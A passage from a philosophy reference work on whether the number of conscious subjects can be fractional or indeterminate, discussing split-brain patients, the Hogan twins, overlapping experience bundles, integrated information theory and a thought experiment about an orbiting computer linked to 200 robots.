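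The share of fibres also leaves out which fibres remain and how long the brain has had to adapt. Researchers tested another patient, who had kept only the back of the callosum, within six months of surgery and found that some abilities were disconnected and others were not. BT was first tested about six years after his operation, so he may have had similar problems at first. If he did, his behaviour changed while the number of cut fibres stayed the same.

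A more complicated rule could still hold, in which the number of subjects stays close to one until nearly all the fibres are gone and then rises steeply through fractional values to two. BT is one patient who took a short series of bedside tests, and nobody has measured what happens when less than his remaining centimetre is intact.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, went further at the 2026 symposium. He argued that the German patients support the theory's implication that cutting a few more fibres at some exact point would split one mind into two. BT behaves as if he has one mind, and the patients with complete cuts behave as if they have two. This fits a sudden split, but it fits a gradual change within the last centimetre equally well. Showing that the change is sudden would require patients whose cuts ended much closer to the supposed point,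 and a way to tell one mind from two that doesn't assume the theory.

### What "1.5 minds" would leave out

Bekir and colleagues calculate a "Disconnection Score" for each task: the proportion of correct answers when one hemisphere can do the task alone, minus the proportion when the hemispheres have to cooperate. They don't treat the score as a number of minds, but someone might be tempted to add it to one to get such a number. NR scores 7/8 − 3/8, or 0.5, for locating touch, which would give him 1.5 minds. He would have 1.4 for counting fingers and exactly one for copying block patterns, which he could do perfectly with either hand.

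The scale also doesn't correct for guessing. NR had four fingers to choose from in the touch task, so he would have been right about a quarter of the time by chance. Even if nothing crossed between his hemispheres, his expected score would be 7/8 − 1/4, or about 0.63, well short of two minds. The score is useful for comparing patients, but it measures performance on a task and has no fixed relation to the number of minds.

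As with the workspace, the decimal could instead be an expected count or a measure of closeness to a border, and neither would mean that the patient has one and a half minds. A true fraction would mean something like half of a second subject. Bostrom's unreliable computer gives that idea some meaning, but cutting the callosum doesn't make the neurons on either side less reliable. The right hemisphere may have less language and a narrower range of experience than the left, but a subject with a narrower range of experience is still one subject.

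Even if everyone agreed on what "1.5 minds" meant, describing split-brain patients that way would hide interesting differences in what they can do. Bayne mentions that one patient, L.B., could name things on the left of his view but couldn't combine them with things on the right, while another, N.G., could combine the two sides but couldn't name what was on the left.

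## Two brains that gradually fuse: counting overlapping fields of experience

Split-brain surgery disconnects the two hemispheres of a brain. Luke Roelofs's thought experiment reverses this process, with someone joining two separate conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) had already described something similar and compared it to a split-brain operation in reverse. They suggested that people might link their brains through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with a brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts do.

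Both people can stay fully conscious throughout such a fusion, and each experience may be definite. The fusion changes which experiences go together. Partway through, the two people might share some experiences but not others, so anyone counting subjects has to decide how to count overlapping fields of experience.

### The Hogan twins

The nearest real counterpart is a pair of Canadian twins, Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006 with their heads joined. Dominus (2011) reports in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* that brain images show a thin line of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls it a "thalamic bridge" because he believes it links one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from most of the senses. Several neuroscientists who saw only one image were reluctant to confirm the exact anatomy, though many thought the brains were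 probably connected.

In *A case of shared consciousness*, the philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020) collects documentary and newspaper reports about the twins. Tatiana can cover her eyes and report what Krista sees with either eye, and Krista can report what Tatiana sees with one of hers. Each can tell when and where someone touches the other. After Tatiana landed on her buttock in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads.

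Very little of this evidence comes from controlled tests. When the twins were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. He recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, which processes vision, and got the same result with the roles reversed. He never published the results. Some neuroscientists told Dominus that scalp electrodes are too imprecise to show which region responded, though most would agree that any response suggests some connection. Dominus reported in 2011 that nobody had done a controlled study. The girls' step-grandfather would allow whatever their health required, but not experiments.

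Nine years later, Tom Cochrane could still find no thorough first-hand scientific report and relied mainly on television documentaries, which tend to pick the most entertaining incidents. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) warns that parents often swear their child has special abilities that then vanish in formal tests. The best-known anecdote about the twins also comes in two versions. In the one Dominus heard, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. In the one Cochrane took from a later documentary, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Children's tastes change, so both stories may be true, but neither can replace a blind taste test.

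Some of the claims would be easy to check. Tom Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud at the same time.

Even perfect results would not settle the number of subjects, because information can pass between two brains without the two sharing any experience. The surgeon, for example, thinks a visual signal reaches one girl's thalamus and then divides, with one branch going to her own visual cortex and the other crossing the bridge to her sister's. If so, there may be two similar experiences with a single cause, as when two people watch the same television. The twins would then be two subjects, with no shared experience to complicate the count.

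Tom Cochrane argues that the twins more probably share some experiences outright. When someone strokes Krista's cheek, a single sensation would belong to both Krista's field of experience and Tatiana's. He admits that almost anything the twins could say or do is compatible with two entirely separate streams of consciousness, so he relies on a general principle that the brain realises each conscious content in a particular place. He thinks the twins probably don't have a single unified consciousness, mainly because each can do things that the other can't. If only Krista can move a certain leg, presumably only she has the feeling of moving it.

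### When unity doesn't carry over

If the twins share the sensation in Krista's cheek, the unity between experiences is intransitive. The sensation is unified with both Krista's feeling of moving her left arm and Tatiana's feeling of moving her right arm, but those two feelings aren't unified with each other.

Tom Cochrane illustrates the idea with a musical chord. Suppose the twins share a single experience of the note D. One hears it with an F sharp, which makes a major third, and the other hears it with an F natural, which makes a minor third. Neither twin hears all three notes. Their overall experiences differ, but Cochrane argues that the D contributes the same recognisable quality to each.

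One objection is that context changes how things feel, so part of one person's experience can't be transferred unchanged to another's. In White's illusion, for instance, patches of the same shade look lighter or darker depending on the colours around them. Tom Cochrane accepts that a single experience can't have two conflicting qualities, but he replies that many effects of context don't change the shared part. Two people might share a taste but disagree about whether it is pleasant because they attend to different aspects of it or associate it with different things. He is less sure what to say about White's illusion. This seems to limit sharing, since two subjects can share a quality that depends on the whole field only if they also share whatever produces it.

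Schwitzgebel and Nelson list Michael Lockwood, Michael Tye, Elizabeth Schechter, Jenelle Salisbury and Helen Yetter-Chappell as defenders of intransitive unity, and Barry Dainton, Susan Hurley, Tim Bayne and Jonathan Vogel as critics. Part of the view's appeal comes from split-brain patients. Each hemisphere's experience of an object could be unified with a shared emotion but not with the other hemisphere's experience. Dainton and Bayne object that we can't imagine such a state. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as they do about borderline consciousness, that nobody could imagine it in a single unified act because the state itself isn't unified.

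The idea that fields of experience can overlap fits both main accounts of unity. If experiences are unified by being parts of a larger experience, then one larger experience could contain the D and the F sharp while another contained the D and the F natural. If unity is a basic relation between pairs of experiences, that relation may not be transitive. Neither account makes unity transitive by definition, so critics need a further argument, and being unable to imagine overlapping fields is a weak one. But defenders have no confirmed example, because the twins and the split-brain patients can both be described without overlap.

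### Two subjects either way

Schwitzgebel and Nelson examine how intransitive unity affects a count by describing two extreme cases involving a pair of aliens whose brains share some tissue.

In Tiny Overlap, each alien has a million vivid experiences of its own, and the two share only the faint sound of a distant motor. It seems natural to call them two subjects with one experience in common. In Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences, and the only two they don't share are a green dot at the far left of the visual field and a red dot at the far right. Each dot is unified with all the shared experiences but not with the other dot. It seems natural to call this one subject who is very slightly disunified.

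Defining a subject as a maximal bundle of experiences gives a different answer. If we draw experiences as points and join unified experiences with lines, we count subjects by counting maximal cliques, which are groups of points that are all joined to one another and can't be enlarged without losing that property.

Tiny Overlap has 2,000,001 points. The first alien's million private experiences and the sound of the motor form one bundle, and the second alien's million and the same sound form another. Massive Overlap has 1,000,002 points. The million shared experiences form one bundle with the green dot and another with the red dot. Each case therefore contains exactly two subjects, and each bundle has 1,000,001 members.

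The cases differ in how many lines are missing. In Tiny Overlap, no line joins any of the first alien's million private experiences to any of the second's, so a trillion possible lines are missing. In Massive Overlap, only one line out of about 500 billion is missing. If the green and red dots became unified, the two bundles would merge and the count would drop from two to one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't think this drop should worry anyone who dislikes sharp changes. They compare it to a sheet of paper with two sets written on it, [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Erasing the 1 and the 4 leaves the same set written twice, so the number of sets falls from two to one, though only two numerals have gone. Similarly, the experiences could change gradually while the number of fields jumped. Fields of experience might then always come in whole numbers, like overlapping regions of space, even when they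 share nearly everything.

They still find this way of restoring whole numbers unhelpful, because it gives the wrong result for Massive Overlap. The system behaves almost exactly like one subject, and would notice almost nothing unusual if it examined its own experience. Calling it two subjects because of a green dot and a red dot would be misleading for nearly every purpose. The result would be especially awkward if Dennett was right that ordinary people are often not fully unified, since many of us would then be several subjects. The method also needs definite lines between definite points, so it can't help when it's unclear whether an experience exists or whether two experiences are unified.

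A small extension of Massive Overlap makes the problem much worse. Suppose there are twenty pairs of experiences like the green and red dots, and each member of a pair is unified with everything except its partner. A maximal bundle must contain all the shared experiences and exactly one member of each pair. The system therefore contains 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, subjects, although only twenty unity relations are missing. With thirty such pairs, there would be more than a billion.

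### A decimal for overlap

A decimal can separate the two cases. The measure here is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from the literature. It divides the number of distinct experiences in the whole system by the average number in a bundle:

*overlap-adjusted count = distinct experiences ÷ mean bundle size*

For Tiny Overlap, this is 2,000,001 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 1.999999. For Massive Overlap, it is 1,000,002 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 1.000001. If two bundles each have half a million private experiences and share another half million, it is 1,500,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.5. Bundles that don't overlap give the ordinary whole number, whatever their sizes. The system with twenty disunified pairs, which had over a million subjects under the strict method, has about 1.00002 under this one.

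The 1.5 here has a clearer meaning than "1.5 minds" has for a split-brain patient, because it comes from a definite amount of sharing. There are two whole bundles, and the decimal shows how much they overlap, not that one of them is half a subject.

The measure works less well when the bundles differ greatly in size. Suppose one has 1,000 experiences and the other has 11, ten of which it shares with the first. The system has 1,001 distinct experiences and a mean bundle size of 505.5, so the adjusted count is about 1.98, although the small bundle has only one experience of its own. If that experience ends, the remaining ten no longer form a separate bundle, and the count falls from 1.98 to 1, which is the kind of jump a fractional count was supposed to avoid.

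A more basic problem is that the measure requires counting experiences, but, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge, there may be no single correct way to divide experience. Hearing an orchestra might be one experience, one for each instrument, or one for each note. John Searle and Michael Tye hold that a unified field is always a single experience.

| How experiences are divided | Tiny Overlap | Massive Overlap |
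|---|---|---|
| Finely, as in the original cases | 2,000,001 ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 1.999999 | 1,000,002 ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 1.000001 |
| Into three blocks: the shared part and each private part | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| One experience for each whole field | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |

With three blocks, both cases look the same. The middle block is unified with each of the other two, which aren't unified with each other, and the diagram doesn't show that the middle block is tiny in one case and enormous in the other. There are two bundles however we divide the experiences, so the whole number is the more stable result, though the less informative one.

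The decimal could still be well defined if we measured experiences instead of counting them. Two overlapping regions of a map have a definite total area and average area, however finely we divide the map. A measure of experience would likewise have to give the same total for the orchestra whether we treated it as one experience or a hundred. There is no agreed measure of this kind. Detail, vividness and share of attention are all candidates, but they would give different decimals for the same pair of aliens. Without such a measure, the illustration supports at most an ordering, in which Massive Overlap is closer to one subject than Tiny Overlap is.

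### Counting nearly identical things as one

David Lewis suggested another way to count overlapping things, in response to a puzzle about clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* explains that the puzzle arises for any object without a clear border. A cloud thins out at the edges, so it is unclear which droplets belong to it. Millions of slightly different collections of droplets seem equally good candidates for being the cloud. If each is a cloud, there are millions of clouds where we thought there was one.

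Lewis answers, according to Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, that we ordinarily count by "almost-identity". Strictly speaking, the candidates are all different, but they are so nearly the same that it is natural and correct to say there is one cloud.

The same rule gives the expected answers for the aliens. In Massive Overlap, the bundles differ by one experience in a million, so they count as one subject. In Tiny Overlap, they have almost nothing in common, so they count as two. The rule doesn't need an exact number of experiences, because we can often see that two things are nearly the same without dividing them into units. It also gives a whole number of subjects in each clear case, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to avoid fractional subjects.

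The rule gives no definite answer partway through the fusion. When two bundles share half their experiences, or 80 per cent, it is unclear whether they are nearly identical, and an exact cutoff would be arbitrary. The set {1,2} then seems the right way to record the number of minds. So the count might start at 2, become indeterminate, and end at 1.

Long chains raise a different difficulty. Imagine 200 experiences numbered in order, each unified with every other experience whose number is within 99 of its own. They form 101 bundles, the first containing experiences 1 to 100, the second 2 to 101, and so on up to the last, which contains 101 to 200. Each bundle shares 99 of its 100 experiences with the next, so each pair of neighbours should count as one subject. But the first and last bundles share no experiences, so they can't be the same subject. Near-identity isn't transitive, so the rule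 needs some further way of deciding where to stop.

| Case | Maximal bundles | Counting by near-identity | Overlap-adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Overlap | 2 | 2 | 1.999999 |
| Two bundles that share half their experiences | 2 | {1,2} | 1.5 |
| Massive Overlap | 2 | 1 | 1.000001 |
| A million shared experiences and twenty disunified pairs | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1.00002 |
| Chain of 200 experiences | 101 | No clear answer | 2 |

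The decimal for the chain is 2, since it has 200 experiences and each bundle contains 100. But two separate subjects with 100 experiences each would also get 2, and they would be a very different system. To record the difference, we would need to describe the network of overlaps.

The right method may also depend on the purpose of the count. Segal cites Jonathan Simon's point that if every slightly different candidate for being you is a separate conscious being, a larger body contains far more of them. A rule of relieving the pain of as many beings as possible would then favour giving a kidney to the larger of two patients. Roelofs replies that the rule is true only if we count by near-identity, which removes the bias towards large patients. Segal sees no reason to count that way in ethics and finds it overwhelmingly plausible that we should count strictly.

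Near-identity is easier to defend for Massive Overlap than for Segal's cases. His candidates differ in their atoms, and someone might think that each has its own complete set of pains. The two bundles in Massive Overlap share the same pains, so treating them as two sufferers would count each pain twice. Some philosophers would still count them twice. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* rejects the idea that subjects matter only as containers for experiences, and suggests that if one subject is in intense pain, it would be worse if a second subject felt that same pain too.

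### A sharp merger in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory rules out overlapping subjects. It assigns each system a quantity, Φ ("phi"), that measures roughly how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, so a brain can't be conscious at the same time as a slightly smaller part of itself or a slightly larger system that contains it.

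In a simplified version of Roelofs's fusion, each brain has a constant Φ of 10, and the joined pair is the only other candidate we consider. The pair's Φ starts near zero and rises with each new connection. At 9.99, there are still two subjects, because each brain has a higher Φ than the pair. At 10.01, the pair is the only subject, and neither brain is conscious on its own. A single connection could be enough to take the pair past 10.

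Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to this kind of sharp line in the theory. If a thousand brains, each with a Φ of 10, were gradually joined into a single network, one connection could reduce the number of subjects from a thousand to one. Every neuron might still behave almost exactly as before, and the thousand people might go on talking as they always had. Schwitzgebel complained in a 2014 blog post that exclusion would make consciousness nearly irrelevant.

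Defenders of the theory answer that exclusion reflects something we already know about experience, which is that every experience is definite. Your present experience, they say, includes certain things and leaves out others, and there is no second experience alongside it with slightly more or less in it. They argue that if experience has definite borders, its physical basis must have them too. They can add that no physical quantity jumps when the brains merge. The pair's Φ rises by a tiny amount, as it did at every earlier step, and the count changes because the pair's Φ now exceeds that of each brain alone.

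They can also point out that some rule of this kind is needed. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, describe a "boundary problem" for any numerical measure of consciousness. If a measure implies that your brain is conscious, it will usually imply the same for many parts of your brain, for your brain plus some irrelevant attachment, and for groups of people. Unless something singles out the right system, we end up with an absurd number of minds. They consider applying the measure to every possible combination of a system's parts and looking for "hotspots" where it peaks. A split brain with two peaks would then have two minds. But they regard this as ad hoc, and point out that we would have little reason to trust it in unfamiliar cases, because we can't check the result against the mind itself.

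The reply about definiteness is the weaker of the two. People's sense that their experience has clear borders comes from ordinary, fully connected brains, and it might be wrong for two half-joined brains. The boundary problem shows that a theory needs some way of choosing between overlapping systems, but not that it must choose only one. A theory could allow several overlapping systems to be conscious and then treat the nearly identical ones as one.

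Christof Koch seems happy to have the theory tested by fusion. Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025) reports that he suggested, during a debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, that the two of them could share a brain through a Neuralink device. The experiment would face the same obstacle as research on split-brain patients. The two men could report what they felt, but a sudden change in their reports wouldn't show whether the number of subjects had suddenly changed or only their ability to speak as one.

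### A subject for every combination

Roelofs, who devised the fusion case, has a different way of keeping the count of subjects in whole numbers. As a radical panpsychist, Roelofs counts each brain, the pair and every scattered collection of their particles as subjects from the start, so connecting the brains neither creates nor removes a subject.

If a region contains *n* basic particles and every combination of them counts as a subject, the number of subjects is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Three particles give seven subjects, and each additional particle doubles the total and adds one. Rearranging the particles doesn't change the total, so it stays the same throughout the fusion as long as the number of particles does.

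This leaves most of the original puzzle unsolved. Roelofs still thinks that two *intelligent* subjects become one during the fusion and, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson note, that there is no exact moment when this happens. Anyone who wants to know whether there are two people in the room or one will care about the number of intelligent subjects, which may be indeterminate even if the total number of subjects never changes.

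Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, raise a problem for views that imply such enormous numbers. They consider the view that a material thing's own make-up determines whether it is conscious, and that any collection of particles is a thing. On this view, if you would still be conscious without one of your skin cells, then the part of you that excludes that cell is conscious now. Because the number of collections doubles with every added particle, a slightly heavier person contains vastly more conscious beings than a lighter one. One of them weighs about 20 kilograms more than the other, which gives him at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> times as many parts.

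Their argument depends on an analogy with two prisons. Suppose you are in either the West Prison or the East Prison, and you think it equally likely that the prisoners are evenly divided or that the West Prison has 99 times as many. If you then learn that you are in the East Prison, your confidence in the lopsided division should fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent (1/51). By the same reasoning, if almost all the conscious beings on Earth were parts of the heaviest whale, you should have expected to be one of them. Since you aren't, you should be nearly certain that the view is false.

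Neither author accepts the argument in the end. The lighter one denies that learning where you are should change your confidence in a general theory. The heavier one thinks all the overlapping beings in his body are aware of exactly the same things, so it makes no sense to ask which of them he is. His answer resembles the bundle definition, on which lumps of matter that share the same experiences together make up one subject.

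In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs argues that many overlapping minds are no worse than many overlapping clouds, and that the metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for treating minds differently all fail. Even if this is right, we learn very little about the fusion from a count that is astronomically large for one sleeping person and stays the same when two people merge.

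### If unity is fundamental

In a gradual fusion, some lines in the diagram may be in doubt. For instance, it may be unclear for a while whether one person's taste of tea is unified with the other's memory of home.

If nothing fundamental is vague and unity is fundamental, then unity can't be vague and there are no doubtful lines. Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite Mark Heller for the first premise and Roelofs for the second, which workspace theorists can reject.

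Someone who accepts both premises can still believe that unity comes in exact degrees. Suppose the tea and the memory are unified to degree 0.6, where 0 means separate and 1 means fully unified. If two experiences need unity of at least 0.5 to share a subject, these belong to one subject, but if they need at least 0.7, they belong to two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the definition of a subject may need to refer to "sufficient" unity, and that there may be no single best way to decide what is sufficient. If there isn't, the count is {1,2} even though the degree of unity is exact.

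The argument also does not count against intransitive unity. In Massive Overlap, every experience definitely exists, and every line is definitely present or absent. Any vagueness about whether to call the system one subject or two comes from the word "subject", which we need not take to name something fundamental.

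## An orbiting computer with two hundred robots: vectors, regions and networks

When two brains fuse, there is only one join to describe, but a system with hundreds of parts could be joined tightly in some places and loosely in others. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe such a system in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, adapted from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet. Ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots, labelled A1 to J20, are on the surface, in constant contact with Aleph by satellite.

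They assume that a computer could be conscious in a broadly human way, and that what matters is how its parts process and exchange information. Readers who think consciousness needs a brain can imagine that each robot has a modified organic brain with a computer interface, which is closer to Leckie's story. The 2023 paper counts minds and persons, while their 2025 paper returns to the case and counts conscious subjects in the narrower sense of bundles of unified experiences.

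### One mind, 200 or 201

In some arrangements, the minds are easy to count. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it camera and microphone feeds, there is one mind with many sense organs. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays their messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange limited signals, which the receiver has to interpret before they affect what it believes or does, there are 201. But if the signals are so fast, rich and direct that it hardly matters whether processing happens in Aleph or in a robot, there is again one mind, spread over 201 places.

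Between these extremes, Aleph and the robots work out together what to believe and do. Suppose Platoon A looks at a field of flowers. Sixteen of its robots judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph could adopt the majority view or take the average, (16 × 50 + 4 × 70) / 20, which is 54 per cent. Aleph then sends its verdict back, and the four dissenters might accept it or settle on a compromise.

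Decisions can work in the same way. If A1's plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan for A1 to pick another has a strength of 2.6, A1 follows the stronger plan, regardless of where it began. Some memories might be written records in a cabin or on the robots' bodies, and Aleph might be unable to tell whether a report came from one of these or from a robot's internal memory.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that, as they wrote, they kept slipping into picturing either separate minds in conversation or parts of a single mind. They ask readers to imagine a system that is not determinately either.

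### Introspection and communication

The 2023 paper responds to Kammerer and Frankish's *What forms could introspective systems take?* (2023), which defines introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Whether a process counts as introspection therefore depends on whose states it represents.

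Suppose Aleph sends A3 a correction that should change A3's estimate to 60 per cent blue. The correction might not work perfectly, so Aleph predicts A3's new estimate and compares the prediction with a signal from A3. Aleph is introspecting if A3 is part of its mind, but communicating with somebody else if A3 has a mind of its own. The same signals could travel in either case, so when it is unclear whether there is one mind or two, it is also unclear whether Aleph is introspecting or communicating.

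Kammerer and Frankish classify possible forms of introspection by how direct, conceptual and flexible they are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest a further dimension, from representing one's own mind to representing another's, with intermediate cases. They infer unclear introspection from an unclear number of minds, so using that inference to prove that the number is unclear would be circular. The example still helps their case because it shows how asking a question could gradually turn into introspection. As the connection gets faster and the reply needs less interpretation, no single improvement seems to be the one that joins two minds.

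Introspection and communication could also occur together. If each robot is a mind and the whole system is a further mind, the robots of Platoon A might tell one another their estimates, and the larger mind might learn through this conversation that it is undecided about the flowers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that it might feel the disagreement as ambivalence. There would then be 202 minds, one for each robot, one for Aleph and one for the whole system.

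### Could the number jump from 201 to one?

Someone could avoid unclear counts by counting bodies, which gives 201 however the system works. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject this answer because they are interested in minds, and they think the distance between the parts is irrelevant if signals cross it without meaningful delay.

The system might instead reorganise itself abruptly at some level of connection, as a basketball balanced on the rim falls in or out at the slightest nudge. They accept that this could happen in some designs but see no reason to expect it in all of them.

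Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the name Discrete Phenomenal Realism for the view that the number of streams of experience can jump even if nothing else about the system does. They object that this separates consciousness from psychology to a strange degree, because 201 streams could become one without any robot announcing that it had merged with the others. A realist can accept that result, but then has no behavioural evidence of where the jump occurs.

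### Three different systems that all come to 101

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) warn that if the number of minds is unclear between one and 201, compromising on the midpoint, 101, risks making the system sound too much like 101 ordinary people. They don't work through this point with numbers, so the example that follows is this report's own.

Give each robot a degree of integration with Aleph, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for fully integrated. Suppose that Aleph is conscious and that the robots have no links with one another. Since each fully integrated robot reduces the number of subjects by one, a simple formula is

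*number of subjects = 201 − (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>200</sub>)*

where *d<sub>1</sub>* is the degree for the first robot, and so on. In a mixed system, 100 robots are fully integrated and 100 are fully separate. The formula gives 201 − 100 = 101, and this is determinately correct. Aleph and its hundred robots form one subject, each of the other hundred robots is another, and we could give every one of them a name.

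In a uniform system, all 200 robots are integrated to degree 0.5. The degrees again add up to 100 and the formula again gives 101, but nobody could pick out 101 subjects. The robots are all connected to Aleph in exactly the same way, so nothing could make one a separate subject and another not. In a graded system, the robots have degrees of 1/201, 2/201 and so on up to 200/201, which also add up to 100.

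Suppose we settle the unclear cases by choosing a cutoff and counting a robot as part of Aleph's mind if its degree reaches that cutoff. Any cutoff between 0 and 1 is acceptable, but the same one must apply to every robot.

| System | Formula | Counts that some cutoff gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: 100 robots at 1, 100 at 0 | 101 | 101 only |
| Uniform: all 200 at 0.5 | 101 | 1 or 201 |
| Graded: from 1/201 to 200/201 | 101 | Every whole number from 1 to 201 |

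If all the cutoffs are equally good, the formula gives the average of the counts they produce. For the uniform system, half the cutoffs give one subject and half give 201, so the average is 101. No cutoff gives 101, which is midway between the two counts that cutoffs do give.

Someone who believes in fractional subjects might say that each half-integrated robot adds exactly half a subject. The total of 101 would then be correct, just as one loaf and 200 half-loaves contain as much bread as 101 loaves. But a person who heard only the total would wrongly picture 101 whole subjects instead of one whole subject and 200 halves.

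Mathematicians face a similar problem with fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. *Rules and Algorithms for Objective Construction of Fuzzy Sets* (2024) explains that the scalar size of such a set is the sum of its members' degrees. The formula above calculates this sum for the set of separate subjects, if Aleph belongs to degree 1 and each robot belongs to the degree that it is not integrated. In the 1980s, researchers debated whether the size should be an exact real number or a "fuzzy integer".

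*On the fuzzy cardinality of a fuzzy set* (2006) finds that adding the degrees often gives an unsatisfactory result, and investigates giving each whole number its own degree instead. For the uniform system, this could mean assigning 0.5 to 1, 0.5 to 201 and 0 to the numbers between, which shows that only 1 and 201 are candidates, a fact the average hides.

Adding degrees also allows many very small ones to produce a large total, a problem that *Cardinality of Fuzzy Sets and Accumulation of Small Membership* tries to correct. If Aleph had a million robots, each 99.9 per cent integrated, the formula would give 1 + 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,001 subjects, even though the system would be very close to a single subject because every robot would be almost completely merged with Aleph.

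### What each set would claim

A set of whole numbers avoids the misleading average, but the right set depends on what is in doubt. The set {200,201} is right if the robots are definitely separate subjects and the only doubt is whether Aleph is also one. The set {1,201} leaves open only whether the whole system is joined. It suits the uniform system, because any standard that separates one robot from Aleph separates them all. The set {1, …, 201} makes every whole number in the range a candidate, which suits the graded system.

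In their 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson call the system "indeterminate between 1 and 201", which could mean either {1, 201} or {1, …, 201}. In their 2023 paper, they assume for simplicity that any determinate number would be either 1 or 201, which fits {1, 201} better.

They also mention possibilities that these sets represent badly. There might be ten minds, one for each platoon. The number 10 belongs to {1, …, 201}, but the count would also be ten if the robots were linked only to Aleph, with nine separate and 191 merged with it. Or there might be many overlapping minds. Perhaps every robot is a mind by itself and forms a second mind together with Aleph, and the same is true of every platoon. That makes 200 + 200 + 10 + 10, or 420, which none of the three sets includes.

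### From 200 degrees to 20,100 links

One way to keep the information that is lost in a sum is to list the degrees as a vector, (*d<sub>1</sub>*, *d<sub>2</sub>*, …, *d<sub>200</sub>*). The mixed, uniform and graded systems have the same sum but different vectors. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest a representation of this kind because each robot's integration with the orbiter can vary independently of the others'.

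Another formula could tell these three systems apart, but it would fail to separate others. Any rule that turns several independent degrees into one number without sudden jumps must give many different systems the same number. With two robots, for example, each possible system is a point on a square map, and its number is the height of the land there. However the land slopes, some points must share a height. A rule with sudden jumps might avoid this, but it would bring back the sharp changes that a graded record is supposed to remove.

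Some of the lost information doesn't affect the count. There are about 9 × 10<sup>58</sup> ways to choose which 100 robots are integrated in the mixed system, and each gives exactly 101 subjects. The serious loss is information about how the integration is spread out, since this determines whether there are 101 subjects.

Aleph itself may need an entry in the vector. If it is unclear whether Aleph would be conscious without the robots, then a system with no integration has 200 or 201 subjects, and a list of 200 zeros fits both cases. A 201st number could record how close Aleph is to being a subject.

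The vector is also too simple once robots can link directly with one another. Suppose Aleph is cut off from all the robots, but the twenty robots in each platoon are fully integrated with each other. All 200 degrees of integration with Aleph are zero, so the formula gives 201 subjects. But there are eleven, one for each platoon and one for Aleph. To record this, we need a degree of integration for every pair among the 201 parts. There are 201 × 200 / 2 = 20,100 pairs, of which 200 join a robot to Aleph and 19,900 join two robots.

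Even one number for each pair may be too few. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that broadcasts information about movement to one area and about speech to another, with limited connections between them. Similarly, A3 might share nearly all its perceptions with Aleph but make its own decisions. With separate degrees for perception, action and memory, the table grows to 60,300 numbers. These numbers describe traffic between machines rather than unity itself, so we would still need a theory of consciousness to determine how much traffic, and of what kind, unifies the experiences at either end.

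If the degrees are inexact, a region can replace the list. For example, if each robot's integration with Aleph lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the possible vectors fill a 200-dimensional box, and the formula gives values from 81 to 121.

A region can also show how the degrees depend on one another, which separate ranges can't. Suppose Aleph has a fixed capacity to share among the robots, so that the degrees always add up to 100. The region is then a slice through the box, and the formula gives exactly 101 at every point in it, although no individual degree is exact.

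Schwitzgebel and Nelson add, without developing the idea, that even imaginary numbers might apply, but only if consciousness involves quantum states that complex numbers represent. In quantum theory, complex numbers called amplitudes describe a state, and the squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of an outcome. If a state had amplitudes of 1/√2 for one subject and *i*/√2 for two subjects, each outcome would have a probability of one half. The imaginary number would help describe the state, not the number of subjects. The case of Aleph doesn't require complex numbers, since it concerns ordinary signals between ordinary machines.

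### Clouds and clusters

Nobody could take in a table of 20,100 numbers by reading it, but we can also treat it as a network of 201 points, with a line of some strength between each pair. The network contains the same information as the table, but has a shape we can describe.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that links within each platoon have a strength of 0.9, links between robots in different platoons 0.3, and links with Aleph 0.1. If we treat two parts as joined when the strength of their link reaches some cutoff, the count depends heavily on the cutoff.

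| Cutoff | Number of clusters | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | The whole system |
| 0.2 | 2 | All the robots together, and Aleph |
| 0.5 | 11 | Ten platoons, and Aleph |
| 0.95 | 201 | Every robot, and Aleph |

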